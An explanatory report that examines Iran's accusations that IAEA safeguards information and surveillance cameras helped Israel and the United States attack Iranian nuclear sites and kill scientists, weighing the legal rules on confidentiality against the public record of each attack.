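# Iran's charges that IAEA inspection data enabled sabotage and assassinations

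## What inspectors learn in Iran and how the IAEA must protect it

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), based in Vienna, inspects nuclear programmes to check that governments do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. Iran has accepted its inspections since 1974. Since 2010, Iranian officials have charged that information the agency held, some supplied by Iran and some gathered by inspectors, reached Israel and the United States and helped them kill Iranian scientists and attack Iranian nuclear sites. The IAEA denies this.

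The table lists the main attacks. Iran blames Israel, sometimes together with the United States, for those before 2025. Israel and the United States fought the wars of 2025 and 2026 openly. The dates for those wars come from Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026).

| Date | Attack |
|---|---|
| 12 January 2010 | A bomb kills the physicist Masoud Ali-Mohammadi in Tehran |
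| June 2010 | Security researchers discover Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged centrifuges at Natanz |
| 29 November 2010 | Bombs kill the nuclear scientist Majid Shahriari and wound his colleague Fereydoon Abbasi |
| 23 July 2011 | Gunmen kill Darioush Rezaeinejad |
| 11 January 2012 | A bomb kills Mostafa Ahmadi Roshan, who worked at Natanz |
| 2 July 2020 | An explosion wrecks a centrifuge assembly hall at Natanz |
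| 27 November 2020 | Gunfire kills Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, a senior nuclear scientist |
| 11 April 2021 | An explosion cuts the power to the enrichment halls at Natanz |
| 23 June 2021 | An attack damages a workshop for centrifuge parts at Karaj |
| 13–24 June 2025 | Israel attacks nuclear facilities and kills scientists; the United States bombs three facilities on 22 June |
| From 28 February 2026 | The United States and Israel attack Iran again, including some nuclear sites |

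Many of these sites involve enrichment. Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. To raise that share, engineers convert the uranium into a gas, uranium hexafluoride, and feed it through centrifuges, cylinders that spin fast enough to push the heavier atoms outward. Each centrifuge raises the share only slightly, so engineers connect many of them in a cascade. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to between 3 and 5%, while weapon designers want about 90%, and the same centrifuges can produce both. The agency estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60% on the day the June 2025 war began. Enriching uranium to 60% takes most of the work needed to reach weapons grade.

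### What the three agreements open to inspectors

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), countries without nuclear weapons accept safeguards, which are the accounting, inspections and monitoring the IAEA uses to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Iran and the agency set out the details in a safeguards agreement, published by the agency as *The Text of the Agreement Between Iran and the Agency* (1974). Diplomats cite it by its document number, INFCIRC/214. Iran declares its nuclear material and the plants that hold it, and inspectors check the declaration. On routine visits, they may see only the plant's records and the "strategic points" that the two sides agreed on beforehand. For a plant that enriches uranium above 5%, the annual limit on routine inspections must be at least 450 inspector-days.

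This arrangement works for what a government declares. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while a similar agreement was in force, and an IAEA booklet gives that discovery as a main reason for the model Additional Protocol, which the agency's Board approved in May 1997. A country that adopts the protocol also reports on research that involves no nuclear material, the buildings on its nuclear sites, the manufacture of certain equipment, its uranium mines and its plans for the next ten years. Inspectors may visit such places at short notice. Iran signed its protocol in December 2003 but never ratified it. It applied the protocol voluntarily until February 2006, resumed in January 2016, and stopped again in February 2021.

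The 2016 return was part of the JCPOA, the nuclear deal Iran made with world powers in 2015. The deal let inspectors follow uranium from the ore mill onwards, read enrichment levels from instruments on the pipework, and monitor the workshops where Iran made and assembled centrifuge parts. No safeguards agreement covers those workshops, because they contain no nuclear material.

The IAEA knew the most about Iran between January 2016 and February 2021. When the scientists died between 2010 and 2012, Iran was applying only its safeguards agreement, which does not require it to give the agency anything like a staff list.

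### What the agency holds

Most of it is bookkeeping. The IAEA (2014), in a long explanation of its methods to the Board, put the worldwide intake at around 700,000 accounting entries a year. Iran divides its plants into "material balance areas", zones in which it can measure everything that enters and leaves, and reports each change of inventory within 30 days of the end of the month. An entry identifies the batch and gives its weight and isotopic composition. From time to time the operator takes stock physically, and the inspectors then calculate the material unaccounted for:

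MUF = PB + X − Y − PE

Here PB is the physical inventory at the start of the period, X the additions, Y the removals and PE the physical inventory at the end. Some difference is normal because no measurement is exact, but a large one needs an explanation. An outsider with other purposes would learn from the same ledgers which building held the most valuable material and roughly when it moved.

Design information is a state's description of a facility's layout and operation, and an attacker would want it more than anything else in the archive. Article 43 of the safeguards agreement requires Iran to provide each plant's location, purpose and capacity, the layout of important equipment, and the form and flow of the nuclear material. Iran must also explain who is responsible for accounting for this material. The agency needs all this to decide where to take measurements and put cameras.

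Inspectors then collect their own information. They compare the plant's records with its reports, weigh and sample material, and check seals. Cameras record between visits, and analysts at headquarters review the recordings. Some instruments also send data directly to Vienna. Inspectors take environmental samples by wiping surfaces with cloth, from which a laboratory can pick out single particles. Analysts compare these particles with computer models of the country's declared processes, which can reveal undeclared work.

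The IAEA has a weaker legal basis for interviewing scientists than for its other inspection work. Articles 74 and 75 of the safeguards agreement list what inspectors may do, and they don't include questioning scientists. The IAEA can ask Iran to clarify a report, and in November 2011 the Board called on Iran to provide access to personnel, documents and sites, as the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Investigations of Iran's Nuclear Activities* recounts. But inspectors still need Iran's consent to interview a named scientist. Notes from these interviews fall under the same secrecy rules as other inspection information.

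### The duty of secrecy

The oldest rule is in the agency's founding treaty, its Statute, which the NPT Briefing Book's *The International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026) reprints. Under Article VII.F, the director general and staff may not take instructions from outside the agency. Subject to their responsibilities to the agency, they also may not disclose "any industrial secret or other confidential information" they learn through their work. In the same paragraph, member states promise not to try to influence them.

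The safeguards agreement is stricter and more exact. Under Article 5, the agency must take "every precaution" to protect confidential information, and it may not publish what it learns in carrying out the agreement or communicate it to any state, organisation or person, with two exceptions. The agency may give specific information to the Board, and to staff who need it for their safeguards duties, but only as far as the agency's work requires. The Board may also publish summarised information on nuclear material "if the States directly concerned agree thereto".

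The agreement gives Iran two further protections. Under Article 8, the agency may ask only for the minimum information it needs, and Iran can insist that inspectors study especially sensitive design information inside Iran, so that the drawings never go to Vienna. Article 9 gives Iran a say over who inspects. The director general must submit each proposed inspector's name, nationality, qualifications and grade, and Iran has 30 days to answer. Iran can also withdraw its consent later, which is known as de-designation, and the agreement does not require it to give a reason. The agency must then propose somebody else. The director general can take the matter to the Board only if repeated refusals would impede inspections.

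The Additional Protocol would give the agency much more information, and governments wanted better guarantees that it would be protected. Article 15 of the model text obliges the agency to maintain "a stringent regime" against disclosure. The regime must cover the handling of confidential information, the conditions of staff employment, and procedures for breaches or alleged breaches. The Board must approve it and review it periodically. According to Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck (2010), in *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)*, Iran's delegate joined Germany's during the negotiations in keeping a phrase that extended the same protection to information from the older agreements.

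A separate article on "managed access" lets a government shield parts of a location during a visit. It can do so for reasons that include physical protection, which means guarding nuclear sites against theft and sabotage. A country can therefore keep inspectors away from its alarms and guard posts, but it cannot use the article to stop them from resolving a question about undeclared material.

The Board endorsed the confidentiality regime in March 1997 and adopted a supplement later that year. Kazem Gharibabadi, then Iran's ambassador to the agency, described the regime in a letter that the IAEA circulated as *Communication dated 4 February 2021 from the Permanent Mission* (2021). He wrote that a state may ask the agency to classify a particular document as "safeguards confidential", and that the agency can then never declassify it without that state's consent. The passages he cites give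 safety and commercial ownership as the reasons for secrecy. They do not mention air raids, though by September 2005 Iran had asked the agency to bear in mind the threat of armed attack on Iranian facilities.

### Who reads what

The secretariat, the agency's staff under the director general, keeps safeguards files within a single department. Massimo Aparo wrote as head of the department, in *Meeting the challenge of nuclear verification*, that more than 900 people from 95 countries do its work. Not all of them can open the Iranian files. For each country, a "state evaluation group" under a country officer assesses the evidence, and other staff get access only where their duties require it. The IAEA said in 2014 that it protects safeguards information with a computer network separate from the rest of the agency's, encrypted laptops and memory sticks, logs of all activity, safes for classified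 paper, and outside audits. Staff sign a confidentiality undertaking before they see anything and again when they leave. This account comes from the agency itself and includes no count of attempted or successful breaches.

The next group with access to inspection information is the Board of Governors, whose 35 member states supervise safeguards and generally meet five times a year, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) Board of Governors* (2024). Its members get the director general's reports and technical briefings on them, but not the drawings or the camera footage.

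In practice, the agency's reports reach more people than the Board's members. The agency distributes them through GovAtom, a website for member governments. Gharibabadi wrote in his letter that the site had more than 1,000 users from all the member states, including some who had left their diplomatic posts. He argued that only Board members should see the reports. GovAtom runs on the agency's general network, not the safeguards department's more heavily protected one. Both countries that Iran accuses belong to the agency, and the United States sits on the Board year after year, so they can read what the director general writes about Iran without a leak.

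Finally, some of the information reaches the public. Grossi's report of 4 June 2026 was marked "For official use only", but the Board released it on 10 June. It states that Iran has declared 22 nuclear facilities and lists, to a tenth of a kilogram, how much uranium Iran held at each enrichment level in June 2025. Iran has objected to this practice for years. In a 2014 note carried by the state news agency, IRNA (2014), it complained of "numerous confidential technical details" in a published report. Gharibabadi added the legal argument that Article 5 allows only summarised information to be published, and only if Iran agrees.

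He has a point about the wording. The Board has continued to release detailed reports over Iran's protests, which is hard to reconcile with a clause that makes publication depend on the consent of the state concerned. Whether those reports aided the attacks is a separate question. Stock figures and progress reports can help a government decide whether and when to strike, but they are much less useful for deciding where to aim.

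### What follows a breach

Rosenthal and colleagues record that negotiators of the Additional Protocol proposed stronger measures against breaches of confidentiality in 1996. Germany wanted every member state to treat a breach by an IAEA employee as a violation of its own secrecy laws. Brazil wanted the agency and the injured state to act together against the person responsible, and pointed out how hard it would be to prosecute an inspector who had already left. Spain asked for a clause on the agency's own responsibility, and South Korea for an independent commission to oversee the system. The secretariat replied that the practical measures would need constant updating and should stay out of the treaty, and its view prevailed. Article 15 requires procedures for a breach but leaves the secretariat and the Board to decide who does what, so very little happens automatically.

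A serving employee who leaks can expect discipline from the IAEA. Former employees are still bound to confidentiality, but the agency has mostly lost its power to discipline them. Iran has few options against an individual inspector, since Article 10 of the safeguards agreement gives inspectors privileges and immunities. It has somewhat more recourse against the agency. Article 17 allows a claim under international law for damage that results from safeguards, and Article 22 provides for a tribunal of three arbitrators whose decisions bind both sides. Iran would have to show that the information came from the agency and that the leak led to the damage.

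The larger gap concerns other governments, because the safeguards agreement has only two parties, Iran and the agency. If a diplomat on the Board passes a report to an air force at home, Article 5 does not bind that diplomat's government. Gharibabadi maintained that secrecy is inherently the responsibility of every member and asked the director general to remind them of it. This was a modest request, but little else was available. He also proposed a commission on confidentiality, modeled on one at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. South Korea had suggested something similar 25 years earlier.

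Rosenthal and colleagues wrote in 2010 that they knew of no case in which the agency had violated its duty of confidentiality. They were working for a US government laboratory with US government funding. A later section covers actual leaks and thefts.

### Intelligence that governments give to the agency

Governments also give the IAEA information, and Article VIII of its Statute invites each member to supply whatever it judges would be helpful. The agency calls this "third party information". It includes tips about attempted purchases of nuclear equipment and what governments collect through "national means", a euphemism for spying. The IAEA called it a very small but sometimes important part of the information it holds, and admitted that some of it had turned out to lack credibility. Staff are supposed to check it against everything else they have and, if it holds up, take it first to the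 country concerned.

In the best-known case, Israel stole a large set of documents on Iran's past weapons work, the "Atomic Archive", in 2018 and shared it with the agency. Inspectors visited three undeclared places in 2019 and 2020, and samples from all three contained processed uranium. The Arms Control Association notes that Iran never gave a technically credible explanation for the uranium at two of them.

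Under the rules, a government that gives the IAEA a tip gets nothing in return, though to many Iranians the arrangement looks like a partnership. Article 5 makes no exception for such a government. The staff regulations, which Gharibabadi quotes, are a little looser. They let staff pass unpublished information to a government in the course of their duties or with the director general's authorisation. But an internal regulation cannot release the agency from a treaty with Iran.

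Governments that give the IAEA intelligence still learn something in return. A government that supplied a tip can read in the next Board report that inspectors went to the place and found uranium, and so learn that its source was good. An intelligence service would also learn from the agency's follow-up questions which part of its material the analysts doubt. Neither reveals as much as a floor plan would, but both give the service information it did not have before, and no confidentiality rule could prevent this entirely unless the agency stopped reporting to its members.

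### One plant's design information, from the operator to the Board

If Iran builds a new enrichment plant and declares it, many people will handle the plant's description before any of it appears in a report, and it could leak at any point along the way.

1. Engineers at the plant fill in the agency's design questionnaire. Under the original rule Iran had to submit it about 180 days before nuclear material arrived. A later version of the rule, which Iran stopped applying in February 2021, requires a first submission as soon as a government decides to build. Builders, suppliers and officials at the Atomic Energy Organization of Iran (AEOI), the government body that runs the programme, have the same drawings or better ones. A spy among them, or in their computers, would get everything before the agency got anything.

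2. The AEOI sends the questionnaire to Vienna. Somebody could intercept it on the way. Iran can avoid this for the most sensitive drawings by making inspectors read them in Iran.

3. The safeguards department registers the file and stores it on its separate network. The country officer and the evaluation group work with it. Here the dangers are a disloyal employee and a successful hack, and either would expose the full description.

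4. Inspectors travel to the plant and check the building against the drawings. The agency has to give at least a week's notice, with their names, and Iranian officials may accompany them throughout. The inspectors know the inside of the plant afterwards, and they carry notes and equipment. A foreign service could recruit one of them or steal a laptop.

5. The two sides write down where the measuring points and cameras will be. This produces a second sensitive document, with copies in Tehran and in Vienna, and later a stream of recordings.

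6. Each quarter the secretariat drafts a report for the Board. A few facts about the plant go into it, such as the number of cascades and the type of machine. The text then moves to GovAtom and its thousand or so readers. In December 2020 Iran wrote to the agency in confidence that it would install three more cascades of IR-2m centrifuges, an advanced model, at Natanz. Press TV's *Iran urges IAEA to ensure confidentiality of safeguards info* (2020) reported that the news agency Reuters had obtained the resulting report. Gharibabadi complained that the press had it before Board members could even find it, in a post that the Financial Tribune quoted in *IAEA Slammed for Breach of Confidentiality*.

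7. The Board releases the report, and whatever it contains is public.

More people read the information at the end of this chain, but it contains less detail. Leaks are close to routine by stage 6, but they reveal only a count of machines. The files of the first five stages contain the layout of the halls, and the agency has no part in guarding that layout at the first stage.

Iran has declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors were due to examine its design information in June 2025, but the IAEA cancelled the visit that month. A year later the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was. Iran told the agency in February 2026 that military attacks had hit this plant too. If they did, the attackers did not get its exact location from the agency's files, because the agency did not have it.

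## The charge that the IAEA exposed nuclear scientists

Iran has to describe its nuclear buildings to the IAEA, but not the people who work in them. Even so, Iranian officials have argued almost since the killings of its nuclear scientists began that international bodies exposed the victims. In 2010 they complained about a UN sanctions list. In 2025 an Iranian diplomat accused IAEA staff of handing over scientists' addresses.

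### How the charge grew

Within two weeks of the bombings of 29 November 2010, Iranian authorities were claiming that Majid Shahriari and Fereydoon Abbasi-Davani were targeted because their names were on the list attached to UN resolutions, according to Radio Zamaneh's *UN silence regarding assassinations condemned by Iran* (2010). The Security Council keeps this list so that governments will freeze the assets of the people on it and report their travel. However, the annex to Resolution 1747, reproduced in full in the United Nations' *Security Council Toughens Sanctions Against Iran, Adds Arms Embargo* (2007), includes Abbasi-Davani but not Shahriari. Iran's ambassador to the UN, Mohammad Khazaee, did not mention the list in his formal protest, the United Nations' *Identical letters dated 10 December 2010 from the Permanent Representative* (2010). He blamed "certain quarters" that wanted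 to deprive Iran of nuclear energy.

In November 2011, the IAEA (2011) sent its Board a report with a long annex on Iran's suspected weapons work. Ali Asghar Soltanieh, Iran's envoy to the agency, wrote to Yukiya Amano, then its director general, that the release of scientists' names had made them targets for terrorist groups and for Israeli and American intelligence. *You've Made Our Nuke Scientists Human Targets, Says Iran* (Kreider and Momtaz, 2011) reported that he held Amano responsible for any threat to their lives. According to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA report threatens lives of Iranian scientists*, he also argued that the agency had broken its safeguards agreement with Iran and had leaked the report early to the United States, Britain and France.

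The Jewish Chronicle quoted a passage in which Soltanieh reserved a right to damages, "monetary and otherwise", for any injury or loss of property that might arise from the agency's reports or from decisions others based on them. This extends well beyond harm to scientists, and would also cover an air strike that a government justified by citing a report. Article 17 of the safeguards agreement allows Iran to bring such a claim, but Iran is not known to have done so.

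Mostafa Ahmadi Roshan, who worked at Natanz, died on 11 January 2012 after a motorcyclist stuck a magnetic bomb to his car. Four days later a foreign ministry spokesman said that whoever had disclosed the scientists' names was guilty and should be held to account. He did not mention the IAEA in the remarks carried by ISNA's *Iran blames countries disclose names of scientists* (2012). On 17 January Soltanieh wrote to the chairman of the Board. In the letter, which the agency published in Spanish as IAEA's *Comunicación de fecha 9 de febrero de 2012* (2012), he asked member states to take concrete steps against attacks on scientists but did not allege a leak.

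Two days later, Iran's deputy ambassador, Eshagh Al Habib, told a Security Council debate on the rule of law that there was a "high suspicion" that the killers had identified their victims from the Council's sanctions list and the IAEA's interviews with Iranian scientists. He said that Ahmadi Roshan had recently met inspectors, and that this indicated that the UN bodies may have played a part in leaking information. Reuters named Al Habib as the speaker in a report that The Jerusalem Post printed as *Iran says scientist's killer may have used UN info*. Democracy Now!'s *Iran* (2012) wrongly attributed his words to Khazaee, who, RFE/RL reported, had written a separate letter about the killing.

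Iran's accusation grew harsher after the June 2025 war. *Iran Slams IAEA For Role In Nuke Scientists' Deaths* (Singh, 2025) reports that Hassan Mohseni Fard, Iran's consul general in India, told journalists that "systematic leaks and addresses" from IAEA personnel had enabled Israel to kill 16 scientists and researchers. He also complained that the agency assigned up to a quarter of its monitors to Iran. If that figure is right, the size of Iran's programme is enough to explain it.

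### Whom the agency interviews and whom it names

The 2011 annex is the best public evidence of how the IAEA treats individuals. It names one weapons scientist, Mohsen Fakhrizadeh. Abbasi-Davani also appears in the report, but as head of the AEOI, a post he took up three months after the attempt on his life. An attachment (easiest to read in the copy circulated by the UN Security Council, 2011) lists the departments, projects and research centres of the suspected weapons programme, from "Nuclear Physics" to "Payload Integration", but no people.

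The agency left out the names of the people it had interviewed. Iran had made people available for interviews after announcing a policy of full disclosure in October 2003. In 2007 the agency also interviewed a member of the smuggling network that had supplied Iran with centrifuge technology. Its staff later met a foreign explosives expert who had been in Iran from about 1996 to 2002. The annex describes what these two men told the agency or did in Iran, but does not identify them.

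This protection was incomplete. The annex discusses a paper on fast detonators that two Iranian researchers presented at a conference in Iran in 2005, and a footnote gives their institutions. Anybody who found the conference proceedings would have their names. But Iran itself had given the agency that paper, and the researchers had published a similar one abroad the same year.

Most of what the IAEA knew about individuals came from other governments. More than ten countries had sent it information, including records of foreign travel by people they believed had worked on weapons. They also told it about Fakhrizadeh's role. On this subject, information mostly went from intelligence services to the IAEA, the opposite of what Iran alleges.

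In 2008 the agency showed Iran material from a large set of documents that a member state had supplied. Iran dismissed the allegations as resting on forgeries but acknowledged that some of the people, places and organisations in the documents were real, and the agency reported this to its members. The government that had supplied the documents could therefore learn from the report that Iranian officials had confirmed some of the names, but not which ones, and it presumably believed the documents already. Still, this is a documented case in which the agency's ordinary work, without a leak, gave a foreign government a little information about Iranian personnel.

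### The victims compared with the public lists

If publication led to the killings, the victims should have been named in a published list before they died. The table compares each target with the UN annex of March 2007 and the IAEA report of November 2011. Some press counts add a scientist who died in 2007, but the Iranian authorities attributed his death to a gas leak.

| Target | In the UN annex? | In the IAEA report? | Known contact with inspectors | Timing |
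|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masoud Ali-Mohammadi | No | No | None | Died 22 months before the IAEA report |
| Majid Shahriari | No | No | None | Died almost a year before the report |
| Fereydoon Abbasi-Davani | Yes | Only as head of the AEOI | Dealt with the agency as AEOI head, after the first attack | Survived a bomb 3 years and 8 months after the UN listing; died in June 2025 |
| Darioush Rezaeinejad | No | No | None | Died over three months before the report |
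| Mostafa Ahmadi Roshan | No | No | Iran says he had met inspectors; the IAEA said it did not know him | Died two months after the report |
| Mohsen Fakhrizadeh | Yes | Yes | None; Iran refused an interview | Died 13 years and 8 months after the UN listing, and nine years after the report |
| Other scientists who died in June 2025 | None known | No | None known | Died more than 13 years after the report |

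Three of the men were already dead when the 2011 report came out, so it cannot have contributed to their deaths. Soltanieh's letter makes more sense as a warning about the future, but it was a poor prediction. The next scientist to die was Ahmadi Roshan, whom the agency had not named, and Fakhrizadeh lived for another nine years.

The UN annex matches the attacks slightly better, since it lists two of the six men targeted between 2010 and 2020. But it also lists Seyed Jaber Safdari, as manager of the Natanz enrichment facilities, and Amir Rahimi, as head of the nuclear fuel centre at Isfahan, neither of whom was targeted in those attacks. Ahmadi Roshan, the man from Natanz who was killed, is not in the annex, so the attackers evidently had another way of choosing their targets. The annex may still have drawn attention to Abbasi-Davani, and the dates do not rule that out.

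Fakhrizadeh had the most public exposure of anyone in the table. The UN annex identifies him as a senior defence ministry scientist and a former head of the Physics Research Centre, which the IAEA suspected of secret nuclear work. It also states that the IAEA had asked to interview him and that Iran had refused. That last detail probably came from what the agency had told its members, and any reader would have seen from it that he mattered. The 2011 report also described where he worked, stating that he had moved that February from Malek Ashtar University of Technology in Tehran to an adjacent location, the "Modjeh Site". This is the most useful detail in the report for somebody who wanted to find him, but the agency attributed it to a member state, so at least one government knew it first.

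Iran refused the interview, so notes from it cannot have leaked. The killings cannot explain the refusal, because Iran had refused by March 2007, nearly three years before the first killing. According to the agency, Iran had also stopped engaging substantively on the weapons questions in August 2008. Fear for the scientists' lives may later have become a real reason to keep them away from inspectors, but it was not the original reason.

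In at least one case, Iranian investigators suspected a source other than the IAEA. After gunmen shot Rezaeinejad in July 2011, investigators suspected a colleague with links to "unreliable elements" of passing on information about him, according to *Iranians Finger Mole In Nuclear Scientist Murders* (Schone and Cole, 2011). The story relies on an Associated Press report about an intelligence summary from an unnamed IAEA member state. This is weak evidence because that country may well have had an interest in making Iran look infiltrated.

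### Publication, leaks and deliberate transfer

Iranian officials tend to conflate three accusations that need very different evidence: that the IAEA published scientists' names, that confidential interview material leaked, and that IAEA staff deliberately passed information to Israel.

In Fakhrizadeh's case, the agency did publish a name, but it is less clear whether it was allowed to. Article 5 of the safeguards agreement allowed the name to go into a report for the Board, and the Board then made the report public on 18 November 2011. The article lets the Board publish summarised nuclear data, which does not include a scientist's name. The agency could reply that the name was not Iran's secret, because it had been on a UN list for four years and came from other governments. But the clause, in the text published by the IAEA, covers "any information" that the agency obtains in connection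 with the agreement. Soltanieh therefore had an arguable legal point, though only about one name that was already public. When Kreider and Momtaz asked about the danger to the scientists, the IAEA declined to comment.

The Security Council, not the IAEA, is responsible for the sanctions list and decides who goes on it. France, Germany and the United Kingdom submitted the 2007 resolution. Al Habib spoke of "United Nations bodies" as if they were a single source.

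Ahmadi Roshan's case is the only one in the table where Iran has tied a particular victim to a particular contact with inspectors. *Watchdog rejects Iran accusation over scientist's killing* (Otago Daily Times, 2012) quotes the reply that the agency's spokeswoman, Gill Tudor, gave the day after Al Habib spoke: "The Agency has not released this man's name. We do not know him." The two accounts conflict, though perhaps not completely, because an inspector at Natanz could have dealt with him without anyone in Vienna recognising his name afterwards. In the remarks that Reuters quoted, Al Habib gave neither the date of the meeting nor the inspectors' names. Iran should have had both, since it approves the inspectors and may escort them.

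Even if the meeting took place, it may prove very little. Suppose inspectors had met nine in ten of the staff at Ahmadi Roshan's level. Killers who chose one of those people without the IAEA's help would still have had a nine in ten chance of choosing someone who had met inspectors. If inspectors had met only one in a hundred, the coincidence would be striking. Natanz was under regular inspection, so the share was probably high among staff whose work brought them into contact with visitors, and Iran has the records to calculate it.

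It is also odd that Soltanieh did not mention a leak to the Board two days earlier, since the Board could have asked the secretariat to look into it. Iran instead made the accusation in New York, where a UN spokesman said he was looking into the allegations.

Deliberate transfer is the gravest accusation and, at least in Mohseni Fard's version, the one with the least evidence. Singh's account of his remarks mentions no document, employee or particular address. Iran does not have to give the agency a staff list, let alone home addresses, so IAEA personnel could only have passed on addresses they had collected outside their normal duties. That would amount to spying by inspectors, which is a separate charge. The IAEA denies in general terms that it helped the attackers, but it is not known to have answered Mohseni Fard. The section on leaked and stolen documents examines the files Iran published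 in June 2025, which also bear on deliberate transfer.

### What a name gives an attacker

Anyone who wants to damage a nuclear programme by killing its scientists must first decide which of its many employees matter, and a name with a job description helps with that. The UN Security Council's *UNSC consolidated list of sanctions against Iran concerning nuclear weapons* (2025) describes Abbasi-Davani as a senior defence ministry scientist who worked closely with Fakhrizadeh. It gives two possible years of birth and a birthplace, Abadan, but lists his passport number, national identification number and address as "na".

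The attackers needed much more information than this. A remote-controlled bomb on a motorcycle killed Ali-Mohammadi as he walked past it outside his house, so whoever set it off knew where he lived and could see him coming. Ahmadi Roshan's killer had to know his car and be beside it in traffic. Gunmen shot Rezaeinejad outside his daughter's kindergarten, which suggests somebody had watched the family. Neither the UN annex nor the IAEA's report contains such details, and nobody has shown that the agency's confidential files do.

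After Rezaeinejad's death, Iranian state media first identified him as Darioush Rezaei, a physics professor and expert in neutron transport. Within hours, officials changed this to Darioush Rezaeinejad, an electronics student, the Associated Press reported in Fox News' *Shot Iranian said to be nuclear expert*. An official from an IAEA member state told the AP that Rezaeinejad had worked on high-voltage switches, a key component for detonating a nuclear weapon's explosives. If the official was right, the killers knew about work that the Iranian government did not acknowledge and that they could not have learned about from any public list.

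Publishing a scientist's name therefore helps an attacker most when the attacker knows little. A small armed group with no sources in Iran might learn from the UN annex that Fakhrizadeh was important. An intelligence service that had followed the programme for years would learn much less, and might have supplied the information itself. Both Iran and its adversaries describe the killings as the work of professionals. Iran mainly blames Israel, and a former senior intelligence official told Kreider and Momtaz that people in his field usually assumed Israel was responsible.

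By June 2025, a scientist's name was even less useful to an attacker. Israel's military named eleven scientists it had killed, and media reports brought the total to almost 20, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Significance of the Targeted Nuclear Scientists in the 12-Day War*. Many of their relatives died with them. Abbasi-Davani was among the scientists killed, according to Iran Watch's *Fereidoun Abbasi-Davani*. The Security Council had first listed him 18 years earlier, and he had since run the AEOI in public, so his name was no secret. Israel needed to know where he was on a particular night, and it had other ways to find out.

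## The charge that IAEA cameras helped saboteurs

In 2021 Iranian officials began to suspect the IAEA's equipment as well as its files. That October they told the agency they were investigating whether its surveillance cameras had helped saboteurs attack a centrifuge workshop near Karaj, about 50 kilometres from Tehran. The dispute kept inspectors out of the workshop for months and ended with Iranian security officials examining an IAEA camera while inspectors watched.

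### The attack and the four cameras

The workshop was part of a complex called TESA Karaj. It made rotor tubes, the thin cylinders that spin inside a centrifuge, and bellows, the flexible joints that connect several tubes into one longer rotor. The safeguards agreement does not cover such workshops, but under the JCPOA the IAEA had four cameras there. The cameras helped the agency track the parts and notice if Iran sent any to a secret enrichment plant. Inspectors lost access in February 2021. Iran let the cameras keep recording but held the recordings in the country, under seal, pending restoration of the JCPOA.

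The complex was attacked on 23 June 2021. Iran at first suggested that it had foiled a plot, but satellite images later showed pieces of the roof missing, according to Bloomberg News' *Nuclear Monitors Say Surveillance Gear Missing in Iran* (2021). Sinaiee's *Iran Says IAEA Camera To Be Replaced After 'Meticulous Examination'* (2021) described the attack as a drone strike that many people attributed to Israel. Iran also blamed Israel, which declined to comment. After the attack, Iran took down all four cameras.

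The agency asked about the cameras on 9 July and again on 12 August. On 30 August Iran replied that they were available for "visual observation" at the AEOI, and inspectors saw them on 4 September. Grossi reported to the Board in the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2021) that one camera was in pieces, another was severely damaged and two looked intact. Inspectors recovered the storage media from three cameras and sealed them without looking at the contents. The destroyed camera's storage medium and recording unit were not among its remains.

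On 12 September Grossi and Mohammad Eslami, the head of the AEOI, agreed that inspectors could service the agency's equipment in Iran and replace its storage media. Inspectors did this at every other location between 20 and 22 September, but Iran would not let them into the Karaj workshop. They went anyway on 26 September, and Iran turned them away at the complex, according to an IAEA update that day. It refused them twice more in October. Iran argued that the agreement covered only "servicing", not replacing damaged cameras. Grossi answered that he and Eslami had not excluded any site.

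### Iran's letter and Grossi's reply

In a letter of 28 October, Iran said its security officials and prosecutors were looking into whether "the terrorists" had used the cameras in the attack, according to Davenport (2021), in *Iran Continues Blocking IAEA Access*. The IAEA also published the letter in Russian, as *Сообщение Постоянного представительства Исламской Республики Иран при Агентстве* (2021). In the letter, Iran complained that saboteurs had struck its nuclear sites three times in two years and that the agency had not condemned any of the attacks. Iran did not claim that the cameras had helped the attackers, or suggest how they might have.

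Iran also asked the agency to waive the cameras' legal immunity. The cameras are IAEA property, and an agreement on privileges and immunities protects them from any form of legal process unless the agency expressly waives that protection in a particular case. Without a waiver, an Iranian court could not lawfully order investigators to take a camera apart.

In his report of 17 November, Grossi "categorically" rejected the idea that the cameras had helped anyone attack the complex, according to AFP's *IAEA denies its cameras had role in Iran nuclear site attack* (2021). In the French text, the IAEA's *Vérification et contrôle en République islamique d'Iran* (2021), he reasoned that the cameras are commercially available, that the agency checks them on delivery, and that they stay under its control from then on. He kept the immunity in place but agreed that Iranian authorities could, on request,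 inspect the cameras with IAEA inspectors present.

The check on delivery is the most relevant of these reasons. The claim of permanent control is harder to take literally, because inspectors had not been inside the workshop since February and Iran had held the cameras for weeks after the attack. During those periods the agency could rely only on seals and the cameras' record of tampering. The fact that the cameras are on general sale is also a weaker reason than it may seem. It makes it unlikely that they were purpose-built for spying, but an intelligence service could buy one and study it.

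### How the cameras work

On 17 December Grossi showed journalists in Vienna an IAEA camera. He pointed out the batteries and data storage inside the case, said the camera was "not connected" to any network, and showed how physical tampering would leave a trace, The Jerusalem Post reported. He said the camera was standard equipment and that the agency had between 1,000 and 2,000 of them in use worldwide.

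The agency did not name the Karaj model in its reports on the dispute, but it has described its standard system, the Next Generation Surveillance System. Each camera sits in a container that shows signs of any attempt to open it, and can run on batteries for long periods. The IAEA lists three layers of cryptographic protection. Encryption stops outsiders from viewing the pictures. Authentication lets the agency check that a picture came from the right camera at the right time and that nobody has changed it. Without this check, a government could play old pictures of an idle workshop while its staff made centrifuge parts. A protected core holds the image sensor and the secret keys, and the camera is designed to destroy the keys if somebody breaks in.

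Inspectors also put seals on the equipment. These reveal tampering but do not prevent it. The storage media from Iran carried both an IAEA and an AEOI seal, so neither side could open them without the other finding out.

DT Next's *IAEA showcases new surveillance cameras to be placed at Iran's nuclear site* (2021) reported that Grossi said nobody could tamper with the cameras. The agency describes them as "tamper-indicating", which is a weaker claim. These protections are also aimed mainly at the country under inspection. They are good at revealing that Iran has interfered with a camera, but do much less to reassure Iran that nobody interfered with it before it arrived.

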